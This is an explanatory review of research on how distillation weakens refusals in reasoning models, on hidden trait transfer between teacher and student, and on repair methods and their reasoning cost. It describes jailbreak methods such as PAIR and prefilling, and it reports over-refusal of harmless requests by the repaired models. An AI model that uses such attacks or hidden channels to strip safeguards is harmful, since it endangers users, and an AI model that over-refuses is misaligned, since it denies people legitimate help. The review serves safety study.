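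Thirty examples made up about 3% of that training set. If the effect depends on the share of such examples, DeepSeek's set would have needed about 23,000, which would fit easily among its 177,812 general samples. If it depends on their number, a few dozen might have been enough, but outsiders can't count them.

### Traits the text does not show

Political refusals can pass to a student because the training text contains them, and a careful developer could find and remove them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where such filtering would not work, which they called subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a teacher passes a trait to a student through text that has no visible connection to the trait.

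Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure while repeating it:

1. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats and to think about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter discards every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining lists by ordinary SFT.
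5. The experimenter asks the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found that a student trained only on number lists from a teacher that prefers cats sometimes names the cat as its favorite animal. They also reported the effect with code and with reasoning traces. The reasoning-trace version is the closest to what DeepSeek did, so filtering for correct, harmless solutions may not be enough to keep a teacher's traits out of the student.

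Abilities can pass this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to count letters in words, and it reached 97.6% accuracy. They had it answer 11,000 general instructions and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers. In the better of two set-ups, the copy's letter-counting accuracy rose 32.5 points to 59.8%. A control trained on the original model's answers stayed at its starting level.

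Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which works for models that share a starting point. A simplified version goes like this. Let teacher and student both begin with parameters θ₀, and let the teacher acquire its trait by a small step ε*d* in some direction *d*. For any set of unrelated inputs, let the matrix *J* record how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then shift by about ε*Jd*. A student that trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's takes the step

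$$s = \eta\,\epsilon\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad d \cdot s = \eta\,\epsilon\, \|Jd\|^2 \ge 0$$

where η is the learning rate. A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever the inputs were about. If *d* was the direction that made the teacher fonder of cats, the student becomes fonder of cats too, or at worst stays the same.

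The result depends on both models having the same *J*. A student with different parameters has its own matrix, so the product is no longer a square and could be positive, negative or close to zero. If the models differ in size, their parameters don't correspond at all. The argument also covers only small steps and complete outputs, whereas real students take thousands of steps on sampled words. In the number experiment, the teacher also got its trait from an instruction, not from training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) partly addresses this last limitation. According to a summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), such an instruction works much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity, and the student learns a similar vector.

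Most experiments have found that a shared starting model matters. The letter-counting skill did not transfer to a student from the Nemotron family, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, number lists from an OLMo teacher did not increase a Qwen student's preference for cats, dogs or tigers, and lists from a Qwen teacher did not increase an OLMo student's preference either.

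But the requirement is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of trials with small models and counted how often a student named the teacher's favourite animal with higher probability than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Trials that beat every control | Median gain in those trials (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
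| Pythia models with different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia with OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

So traits can cross between unrelated models, but much less often and much more weakly.

The effect is fragile even when teacher and student share a starting model. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest when the add-on was medium-sized and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also usually disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt and in 12.9% with none, against 8.9% before training. They conclude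 that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues disagree, because they got transfer when training every parameter of a 160-million-parameter model.

These findings predict little hidden transfer to the R1-Distill models, because they and R1 had different starting models. A political refusal in the 70-billion-parameter student is therefore much easier to explain by training samples that contained it than by a hidden signal in mathematics traces. But the prediction rests on experiments with animal preferences in models far smaller than R1, and nobody has tested it directly on R1 and its students.

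Hidden transfer is a more realistic concern when the teacher and student are related models. Dev3, R1's immediate predecessor, was trained on text generated by Dev2, and both started from V3-Base, so an unnoticed quirk in Dev2 could have reached R1. The same risk may apply to NovaSky's Sky-T1, a Qwen model trained on the output of another Qwen model of about the same size.

Starting the student from a model unrelated to the teacher gives less protection against inherited traits when the training uses on-policy distillation. When Tang and colleagues used this method with a teacher that had a preference for bears, the preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. The students' text never mentioned bears, but the teacher's probabilities covered the whole vocabulary, including "bear". When the group removed animal names from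 the calculation in a similar experiment, almost none of the preference passed from a 160-million-parameter teacher to a 410-million-parameter student. A developer who switches from traces to on-policy distillation for better scores should expect to pass on more of the teacher's preferences.

### The skill without the restraint

A student can also fail to learn something that the text does show. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can decide if the correct answer to a question about groups of people depends on a real difference between them, and explain why. For instance, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholic candidates for director of religious education, but a manager hiring a software engineer should ignore ethnicity. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an accuracy of 39.0%. It classified 88.6% of the test questions as involving a relevant difference, when about half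 did, and it often gave no usable answer.

Pan and colleagues had the teacher, a DeepSeek chat model, write explanations for 4,800 training questions. They gave it the right answers and told it not to repeat hateful or toxic content. Training on these explanations raised the student's accuracy to 68.2%. But on 435 of the 1,624 test questions (26.8%), the student's explanation was more harmful than Llama's had been before training. In the diocese example, the student reached the right answer but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. The teacher's own explanations showed the same kinds of harm on only 2.0% of questions, so the student can't have copied most of them.

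Some of this increase comes from answering at all, because a model that dodges a question has less opportunity to say something offensive. The automatic judge that decided which explanations were worse was also the same DeepSeek model that served as teacher, though people agreed with about 85% of its flags in a check of 200 cases. It is still hard to attribute the whole gap between 2.0% and 26.8% to these two factors. The student became careless on new questions even though it had seen thousands of careful explanations. An earlier comparison of stereotyping and toxicity across training methods also found that students of the same teacher could behave quite differently.

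Pan and colleagues then had the teacher write safer explanations for the flagged questions and continued training on them. The number of flagged cases fell from 435 to 119, and accuracy held at 68.8%. However, the flagged questions came from the test set, so the improvement was measured on questions used for training. Across four outside benchmarks, toxicity fell clearly on two, but a hate-speech classifier rated the retrained model worse on two, which Pan and colleagues attributed mostly to classifier errors.

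### When a model teaches itself repeatedly

In all of these experiments the teacher stayed fixed while the student learned. In recursive self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher gets extra text in its prompt that the student doesn't get, and after each update the changed model becomes the next teacher. Developers use self-distillation to improve a model's skills without a stronger teacher.

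Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that this can destroy refusals. They took 20 harmful requests that the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4 answered safely. The extra text for the teacher was a harmless cue such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". Adding either cue to a prompt left the original models at least as cautious as before. Yet after four to six passes through the 20 requests, about 100 updates, the models complied with nearly everything. The figures below are the share of 440 unsafe requests, none used in training, that each model complied with. During training, the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the answers.

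| Training prompts | Qwen3-14B (%) | Phi-4-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 31 | 26 |
| 20 harmful requests | 97 | 94 |
| 5 harmful requests and 15 random harmless ones | 72 | 90 |
| Only harmless prompts, specially selected | 83 | 70 |

These are close to worst cases, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported the stage of training at which each model complied most, before it began to write nonsense. Compliance rose less when the student wrote the answers. Random harmless prompts alone did not cause the problem. The group found harmless prompts that did by taking a model that already had the problem and picking the prompts whose training updates pushed in the same direction. A developer would not make that selection by accident, although a large training set might happen to contain such prompts.

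The effect probably comes from a small shift that accumulates. The cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities, mostly for the first few words of the answer, where refusals begin. The student learns this change, and the next teacher starts from there and adds the cue's effect again. The effect was larger in bigger models, reaching 64 points at 32 billion parameters. Ordinary tests would have missed it because scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall.

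Two controls support this explanation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran plain SFT on the 20 safe answers the first teacher had written, and compliance fell slightly. They also repeated the distillation with the teacher frozen in its original state, instead of letting it change along with the student, and compliance did not rise.

DeepSeek's students went through one round of SFT on text from a fixed teacher, which is much closer to the controls than to the harmful runs. But the control models were trained on safe answers to harmful requests, many of them outright refusals, so their staying cautious is unsurprising. Their results don't show that plain SFT on mathematical text is harmless, and the s1.1 model lost about half of its refusals after that kind of training.

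## Can refusal be restored without losing reasoning ability?

A developer can try to restore a student's refusals by fine-tuning it further on harmful requests paired with safe responses. This training may damage reasoning, much as training on mathematics can damage refusals. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss of reasoning ability the safety tax, a term from a 2025 paper by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues.

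A repair can also cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on most tests of harmful requests. So judging a repair requires measuring how often the model responds harmfully, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how well it still reasons.

Forcing an empty reasoning trace made DeepSeek's distilled models respond safely to almost every plain harmful request without any additional training, but it also removes the reasoning that people download these models for. Most methods that restore refusal while keeping the reasoning use fine-tuning, and they differ mainly in where the safe responses come from.

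### Safe responses from a teacher

Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, a set of 40,000 safety examples with long reasoning traces. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half of them harmless, and had DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student answer each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, and picked one at random. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5, an older model that does not write long traces, answer the same prompts. They then fine-tuned the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students on each set.

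| Student and safety data | StrongReject, safe (%) | WildJailbreak, safe (%) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 36.4 | 49.6 | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| 7B, GPT-3.5 responses | 95.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 53.4 | 61.2 | 83.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 |
| 8B, none | 46.6 | 48.8 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 40.4 |
| 8B, GPT-3.5 responses | 98.1 | 97.2 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 |
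| 8B, SafeChain | 62.3 | 62.8 | 83.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 |

Training on GPT-3.5's responses fixed the safety problem almost completely, but the students then solved fewer than half as many LiveCodeBench problems as before. Training on SafeChain preserved their coding ability but improved safety by only 12 to 17 points. The AIME scores are too noisy to use because Jiang and colleagues tried each problem only once. The 8-billion-parameter student solved 5 problems before SafeChain training and 13 after, a gain that safety data is unlikely to explain.

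SafeChain's modest effect probably comes from its teacher, the 70-billion-parameter student. That model was not very safe itself, and the two repaired students ended up with similar scores. The same data can make a safer model less safe. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on SafeChain, and its rate of harmful responses on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%.

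A stronger teacher does not solve the problem by itself. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's responses. They kept the responses rated safe by ReasoningShield, a classifier built to judge reasoning traces as well as answers, and fine-tuned four models on 1,000 of them and 100 harmless examples.

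To test the result, the researchers used 50 other harmful questions in three forms: asked plainly, reworded to be persuasive, and revised with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt based on the target model's answers. For the 7-billion-parameter student, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 20% on plain questions but only from 66% to 54% under PAIR.

The researchers looked for the cause in R1's traces and found five risky patterns:

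- **Lack of safety awareness:** the trace never recognises that the request is harmful.
- **Strong vacillation:** the trace weighs up whether to fulfil the harmful request itself.
- **Weak vacillation:** the trace rejects the harmful request but hesitates over its framing, such as whether to play a character that the user has asked for.
- **Harmful additions:** the trace mentions dangerous details while explaining the danger.
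- **Inconsistency:** the trace concludes that the model should refuse, and the answer complies anyway.

ReasoningShield removed most of these, but the share of traces with weak vacillation doubled from 33% to 66%, because such traces contain nothing harmful for it to detect. In a test with 250 examples per version, removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not lower the attack success rate. Removing weak vacillation as well cut the rate from 45% to 21%. A student that learns to consider playing along with a jailbreak's framing may then comply with the rest of the jailbreak.

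Only 6.6% of R1's responses were free of all five patterns, so it was more efficient to change the instructions given to the teacher. One set of instructions came from RealSafe-R1, a 2025 project in which R1 wrote 15,000 traces under instructions to look for risks and refuse clearly harmful requests. The researchers also wrote stricter instructions to refuse immediately, ignore fictional framings and begin the answer with "Sorry". They also tried GPT-4o as a teacher and, separately, a fixed refusal after an empty trace.

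| Safety data | 7B: attack success | 7B: reasoning | 7B: over-refusal | 32B: attack success | 32B: reasoning | 32B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 58.4 | 0.8 | 52.0 | 73.5 | 2.0 |
| R1, no special instructions | 38.0 | 58.8 | 2.7 | 31.3 | 73.0 | 0.7 |
| R1, RealSafe instructions | 14.7 | 58.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 75.6 | 4.7 |
| R1, stricter instructions | 6.7 | 58.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 73.4 | 7.3 |
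| GPT-4o, short traces | 7.3 | 59.7 | 12.0 | 1.3 | 75.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixed refusal, empty trace | 63.3 | 58.4 | 10.0 | 26.7 | 54.4 | 3.3 |

Attack success is the average over the three forms of attack, and reasoning is the average of MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Each attack used only 50 questions, so small differences between rows mean little, but the fall from 63.3% to 6.7% is far too large to be due to chance. Short traces worked about as well as long ones, so a student seems to need some reasoning about safety, but not much.

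Without the 100 harmless examples, the 7-billion-parameter student's attack success rate fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but the student refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests. The table may understate over-refusal, because the 100 training examples and the 150 test questions came from the same collection, XSTest.

The largest repair project covered R1 and all six models distilled from it. It was run by Zhang and colleagues at China Unicom, whose Chinese-language tests had found only small differences between the distilled models and their instruction-tuned counterparts. They created about 50,000 training examples. Some covered risky subjects such as discrimination, and others were ordinary reasoning problems meant to preserve the models' skills. They do not say which model, if any, wrote the reasoning in these examples.

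| Average of the six students (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risky content identified correctly | 74.0 | 83.1 |
| Risky questions refused | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Responsible replies | 50.7 | 65.9 |
| Harmful replies | 3.1 | 1.6 |

With R1 included, the refusal rate rose from 60.5% to 68.9%. The paper's text gives the gain as 18.39 points, but the figures in its table give 8.39. The loss in reasoning ability was small. Across the seven models, MATH-500 scores changed by between −3.1 and +1.1 points, and LiveCodeBench scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1. The group did not test over-refusal, and many of the benchmark's risky questions seem to have a harmless answer, so some of the extra refusals could be unnecessary. The same group wrote both the benchmark and the training data, which makes the gains on subjects such as discrimination less surprising.

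### Safe responses from the student itself

Lee and colleagues argue that the best source of safety data is the student. Their argument starts from a filter that accepts only safe responses. Let *p* be the student's probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and let α be the chance that the filter accepts a response drawn from it. The student's own accepted responses then follow the distribution *p*⁺, which is *p*/α for accepted responses and zero for the rest. For any other source *r* that produces only accepted responses, the KL divergence from *r* to the student is

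$$D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p) = \sum_y r(y) \log \frac{r(y)}{\alpha\, p^{+}(y)} = -\log \alpha + D_{\text{KL}}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The first term is the same for every source of safe responses, and the second is zero only when *r* equals *p*⁺. So the student's own safe responses change the student the least, and those from a teacher that responds differently change it more.

In practice, an unsafe student rarely refuses. If α is 0.05, it takes about 20 attempts to get one usable response. ThinkSafe, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, therefore puts an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Llama Guard filters the resulting refusals, and the student trains on those that pass, with the instruction removed from the prompts. The student also trains on its usual responses to harmless prompts.

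The instruction also changes which safe responses the student is likely to give, so the data no longer follow *p*⁺ exactly. ThinkSafe's data are closer to the student than a teacher's would be only if this distortion is smaller than the teacher's mismatch. The group checked this indirectly by measuring how predictable the data were to the student before it was trained on them. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's data had a perplexity of 1.55, roughly equivalent to choosing between one and two equally likely tokens at each step. STAR-1, a rival dataset written by a larger teacher, had a perplexity of 7.35.

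ThinkSafe used SafeChain's prompts and trained only a LoRA add-on. In this table, harmful responses are averaged over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak, and reasoning over AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA:

| Model | Harmful responses (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.0 → 55.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
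| R1-Distill 8B | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |

ThinkSafe did almost no damage to reasoning, but it restored refusal much less well in DeepSeek's students than in the larger Qwen3 models. Lee and colleagues caution that the method assumes a model already knows how to refuse, which may not hold for base models that never had safety training. All three R1-Distill models in the table began as base models.

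Two further experiments support the claim that the source of the data matters. Lee and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, which are about the same size, write safety data for each other. R1-Distill became safer, but Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy. They also removed the reasoning traces from the refusals while keeping them in the harmless responses. The 8-billion-parameter student's average rate of harmful responses and over-refusals rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 67.6% to 64.1%.

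The group then compared ThinkSafe with RL on Qwen3-0.6B. It ran GRPO with a reward for responses that a safety classifier labeled safe, and on-policy self-distillation, in which a copy of the model given the refusal instruction corrects the student's output. It also tried a version of ThinkSafe that adds a penalty for diverging from the original model on harmless prompts.

| Method on Qwen3-0.6B | Safety average (lower is better) | Reasoning | Hours |
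|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 48.2 | 45.0 | none |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with drift penalty | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |

RL took seven times as long as ThinkSafe and left the model less safe, though with slightly better reasoning. The comparison used one recipe on one very small model, so it is weak evidence about RL for larger students.

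### Correcting the student as it writes

On-policy self-distillation did well in that comparison but was slow. Fu and colleagues argue that it is worth the extra time, because SFT spreads its corrections evenly over a response while the decision to refuse depends on a few words. They compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy given a safety instruction in its prompt. The two models' probabilities differed most in the first 10 tokens of a response and much less after the 30th. They also differed greatly at particular words, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly".

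In their method, OPSA, the student writes its own responses while a frozen copy, given a safety instruction, corrects every token. A second instruction tells the copy to be helpful on harmless prompts. To find a good safety instruction, the group wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each turned the model's unsafe answers into safe ones. In three models, the instructions that did this more often also produced safer students.

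Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe on the same prompts, this time training all the parameters. Over-refusal is the average of the results on XSTest and WildBenign. Reasoning covers three tests of mathematics and science and two of coding.

| Model | Harmful responses: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Over-refusal: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Reasoning: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
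| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 0.7 / 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 0.3 / 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 1.7 / 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 0.8 / 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |

OPSA kept more reasoning ability than ThinkSafe in all five models and was safer in four. ThinkSafe's results in this comparison differ considerably from those in its own paper. Training all the parameters made the 8-billion-parameter student much safer but reduced its reasoning ability somewhat. Over-refusal was also higher, mostly because of WildBenign, where the repaired student refused 14.6% of harmless prompts. It refused only 1.3% on XSTest, so testing on a single benchmark can miss over-refusal.

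Neither method made the students robust against determined attackers. In a simple attack called prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant response and lets the model continue. Anyone running a downloaded model can easily do this. OPSA cut the attack's success rate on the 8-billion-parameter student from 26.6% to 0.4%. With human-written jailbreak prompts, the rate fell only from 57.0% to 20.9%, which was worse than ThinkSafe's 10.8%. At least one of those prompts still worked for 98.7% of the harmful tasks.

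Li, An and colleagues (2026) took the idea of a few decisive words further in *SafeSteer*. They built the teacher by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, which made it refuse everything, including harmless requests. They then found the 50 tokens whose probability this raised most consistently, including "illegal" and "unethical". The student answered 100 harmful requests, and the teacher corrected only the student's probabilities for those 50 tokens.

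| Model | Attack success (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 → 0.9 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 → 1.5 | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 → 4.1 | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 → 3.5 | 63.6 → 63.2 |

Correcting the whole vocabulary instead lowered the models' scores on mathematics and coding, by almost 4 points for the smallest Llama model. This supports the idea that the loss in reasoning ability comes partly from changing words unrelated to safety. But all four were instruction-tuned models that already refused most harmful requests, and none had been trained to write long reasoning traces. The 100 requests might be far too few for a student model that complies with harmful requests half the time.

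Restored refusals in a public model also have to survive further training by its users. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, tried to make refusals last by transferring them from SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had rewritten risky web pages in its pretraining data as safe text, refusals and educational articles. SafeLM keeps its refusals unusually well but is poor at most other things. They therefore trained a more capable base model on ordinary instructions while also having it write responses that SafeLM corrected token by token. They then fine-tuned the resulting model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and tested it again.

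| Model | Attack success before GSM8K (%) | Attack success after GSM8K (%) | General ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, the teacher | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, SFT on SafeLM's text | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, corrected by SafeLM | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

All four models looked safe before the mathematics training, so a developer who tested them only right after the repair would have missed the difference. On-policy correction also helped two Llama models larger than the teacher, though less. In the 8-billion-parameter model, attack success after GSM8K training was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% after ordinary safety training. The advantage disappeared once harmful examples made up a fifth or more of the later training data, so this repair offers little protection against a user who tries to remove it. Shang and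 colleagues did not test reasoning models, but the result matters for them because people tend to train them on mathematics.

### When a safe teacher makes the student worse

Training on the responses of a teacher that refuses well can still make a student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages. They tested the models on 3,150 other prompts, on which o1-mini itself gave unsafe responses 3.1% of the time.

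| Student | Jailbreak success: before | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only | GSM8K: before | All o1-mini responses | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

All three students became less safe, although Llama's change could have been due to chance. A language model that sorted the training data rated a third of o1-mini's responses as borderline, meaning safe but careful and nuanced, such as a discussion of a controversial piece of history or a role-play that stopped short of harm. Training only on simple refusals made two of the three students safer than they had been at the start, but Gemma remained less safe than before training. The borderline responses resemble the weak vacillation in R1's traces.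 A strong model can discuss a dangerous subject without saying anything harmful, but a small model that copies the discussion may learn to engage with such subjects without learning what to leave out.

The students' math scores fell in every case, even with the cleaner data. Unlike SafeChain or ThinkSafe, the training set had no traces and no general examples to protect other skills. None of the students became as safe as o1-mini.

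Hidden reasoning may be part of the explanation. OpenAI taught its o1 models to reason about its safety rules, a method it calls deliberative alignment, but a student that sees only o1-mini's answers gets none of that reasoning. STAR-1 is an open attempt to pass on this kind of reasoning. A larger teacher writes traces that apply a safety policy, and a language model picks the best 1,000. In tests by Lee and colleagues, these traces cut the 8-billion-parameter student's rate of harmful responses from 52.0% to 14.1%, but that student also began refusing 12% of harmless requests and scored 3 points lower on reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter student's rate of harmful responses fell only from 57.9% to 49.9%, and the smallest student's from 67.0% to 63.1%.

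### How large is the safety tax?

Several groups repaired the same 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and tested it on MATH-500, which allows a rough comparison. Their measures of harm differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful:

| Repair of R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Harmful responses (%) | MATH-500 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 responses | 53.4 → 1.9 | 86.6 → 70.0 | −16.6 |
| SafeChain | 53.4 → 37.7 | 86.6 → 83.2 | −3.4 |
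| R1, RealSafe instructions | 60.0 → 10.7 | 63.8 → 60.2 | −3.6 |
| R1, stricter instructions | 60.0 → 6.0 | 63.8 → 56.4 | −7.4 |
| GPT-4o, short traces | 60.0 → 6.0 | 63.8 → 64.2 | +0.4 |
| ThinkSafe, LoRA add-on | 52.0 → 24.9 | 87.4 → 87.7 | +0.3 |
| ThinkSafe, all parameters | 54.8 → 10.0 | 89.7 → 84.8 | −4.9 |
| OPSA | 54.8 → 8.8 | 89.7 → 88.1 | −1.6 |

Reasoning ability falls most when the safety data teach the model to answer without reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student's MATH-500 score fell from 92.2% to 52.2% after training on fixed refusals with empty traces, a much larger drop than the 17 points in the first row. When the data include reasoning traces, the loss is usually under 5 points. The two repairs that showed no loss were the short GPT-4o traces and the gentler version of ThinkSafe. However, the model trained on the GPT-4o traces lost 8.5 points on LiveCodeBench, so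 its loss had only moved to another subject.

The results also depend on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried several on the 7-billion-parameter student. The lowest preserved reasoning slightly better but left the model much less safe, while the highest damaged both reasoning and safety.

The newest methods reduce the loss of reasoning ability but don't clearly eliminate it. In Fu and colleagues' results, OPSA lowered accuracy on mathematics and science in all five models. Two of the five still appeared to improve on average, but only because of gains on the two coding tests. DeepSeek's distilled models lost 0.4 and 0.6 points in mathematics and science, and the loss for Qwen3 shrank with size, from 5.8 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 1.1 at 8 billion. Most users could ignore a loss of half a point, but over-refusal is a bigger concern. The repaired models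 refused between 4% and 12% of harmless requests, up from almost none before the repair.

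## Do findings on the R1-Distill models hold for other reasoning models?

Researchers developed most of the fixes for weak refusals on R1-Distill models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and much of the evidence about why reasoning models comply with harmful requests comes from the same models. Papers often present these results as facts about "large reasoning models" in general, but the six R1-Distill models are an unusual sample. They learned only by imitating R1's outputs, and five of them started from models with no refusal training.

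### Why researchers chose them

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its output. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. Anyone with the weights can read and alter these numbers. OpenAI released neither o1's weights nor its reasoning traces. DeepSeek released both for R1, but the model takes up about 1.3 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter student takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good graphics card.

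Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, chose the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students because they reason well and come in several sizes. They cut traces short at different points, in 11 languages, and asked the models to answer immediately. One of their scores gives credit for correct answers that the trace has not yet stated. On school mathematics in English, this score rose from 0.38 for the smallest student to 0.53 for the largest. On competition problems it never passed 0.06, so the students needed most of their written reasoning there.

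Free software also made the work easier. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), another study of the R1-Distill models, credits an open-source package for inspecting activations as a crucial foundation.

### Two experiments on reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, worked with the Llama-8B, Qwen-14B and Qwen-1.5B students. They wanted to control habits such as backtracking, which means dropping one approach and trying another. They collected traces for 500 tasks, had GPT-4o label the sentences by behaviour, and computed a vector for each behaviour:

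$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p)$$

Here *D*₊ is the set of traces that contain the behaviour and *D*₋ is the full set. For *D*₊, *a*(*p*) is the student's average activation over the sentences that show the behaviour, and for *D*₋ it is the average over the whole trace. The difference is a steering vector, which the researchers added to or subtracted from the student's activations while the student worked on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector for backtracking produced more backtracking, and subtracting it produced less. Steering had the same effect on expressing uncertainty and testing examples in all three students.

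In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested which sentences in a reasoning trace determine the answer. They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they had the model continue the trace 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. They compared the final answers of the two sets, counting continuations from before the sentence only if the model replaced it with one of a different meaning. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so the experiment needed roughly 288,000 continuations, which is practical only with a small model on one's own hardware.

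In one problem, the student had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The student began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, and its chance of finishing with the right answer fell from sentence to sentence. In the 13th sentence it started to convert the number to decimal, and its chances rose sharply. Across the 20 traces, sentences that planned or backtracked changed the final answer more than sentences that calculated.

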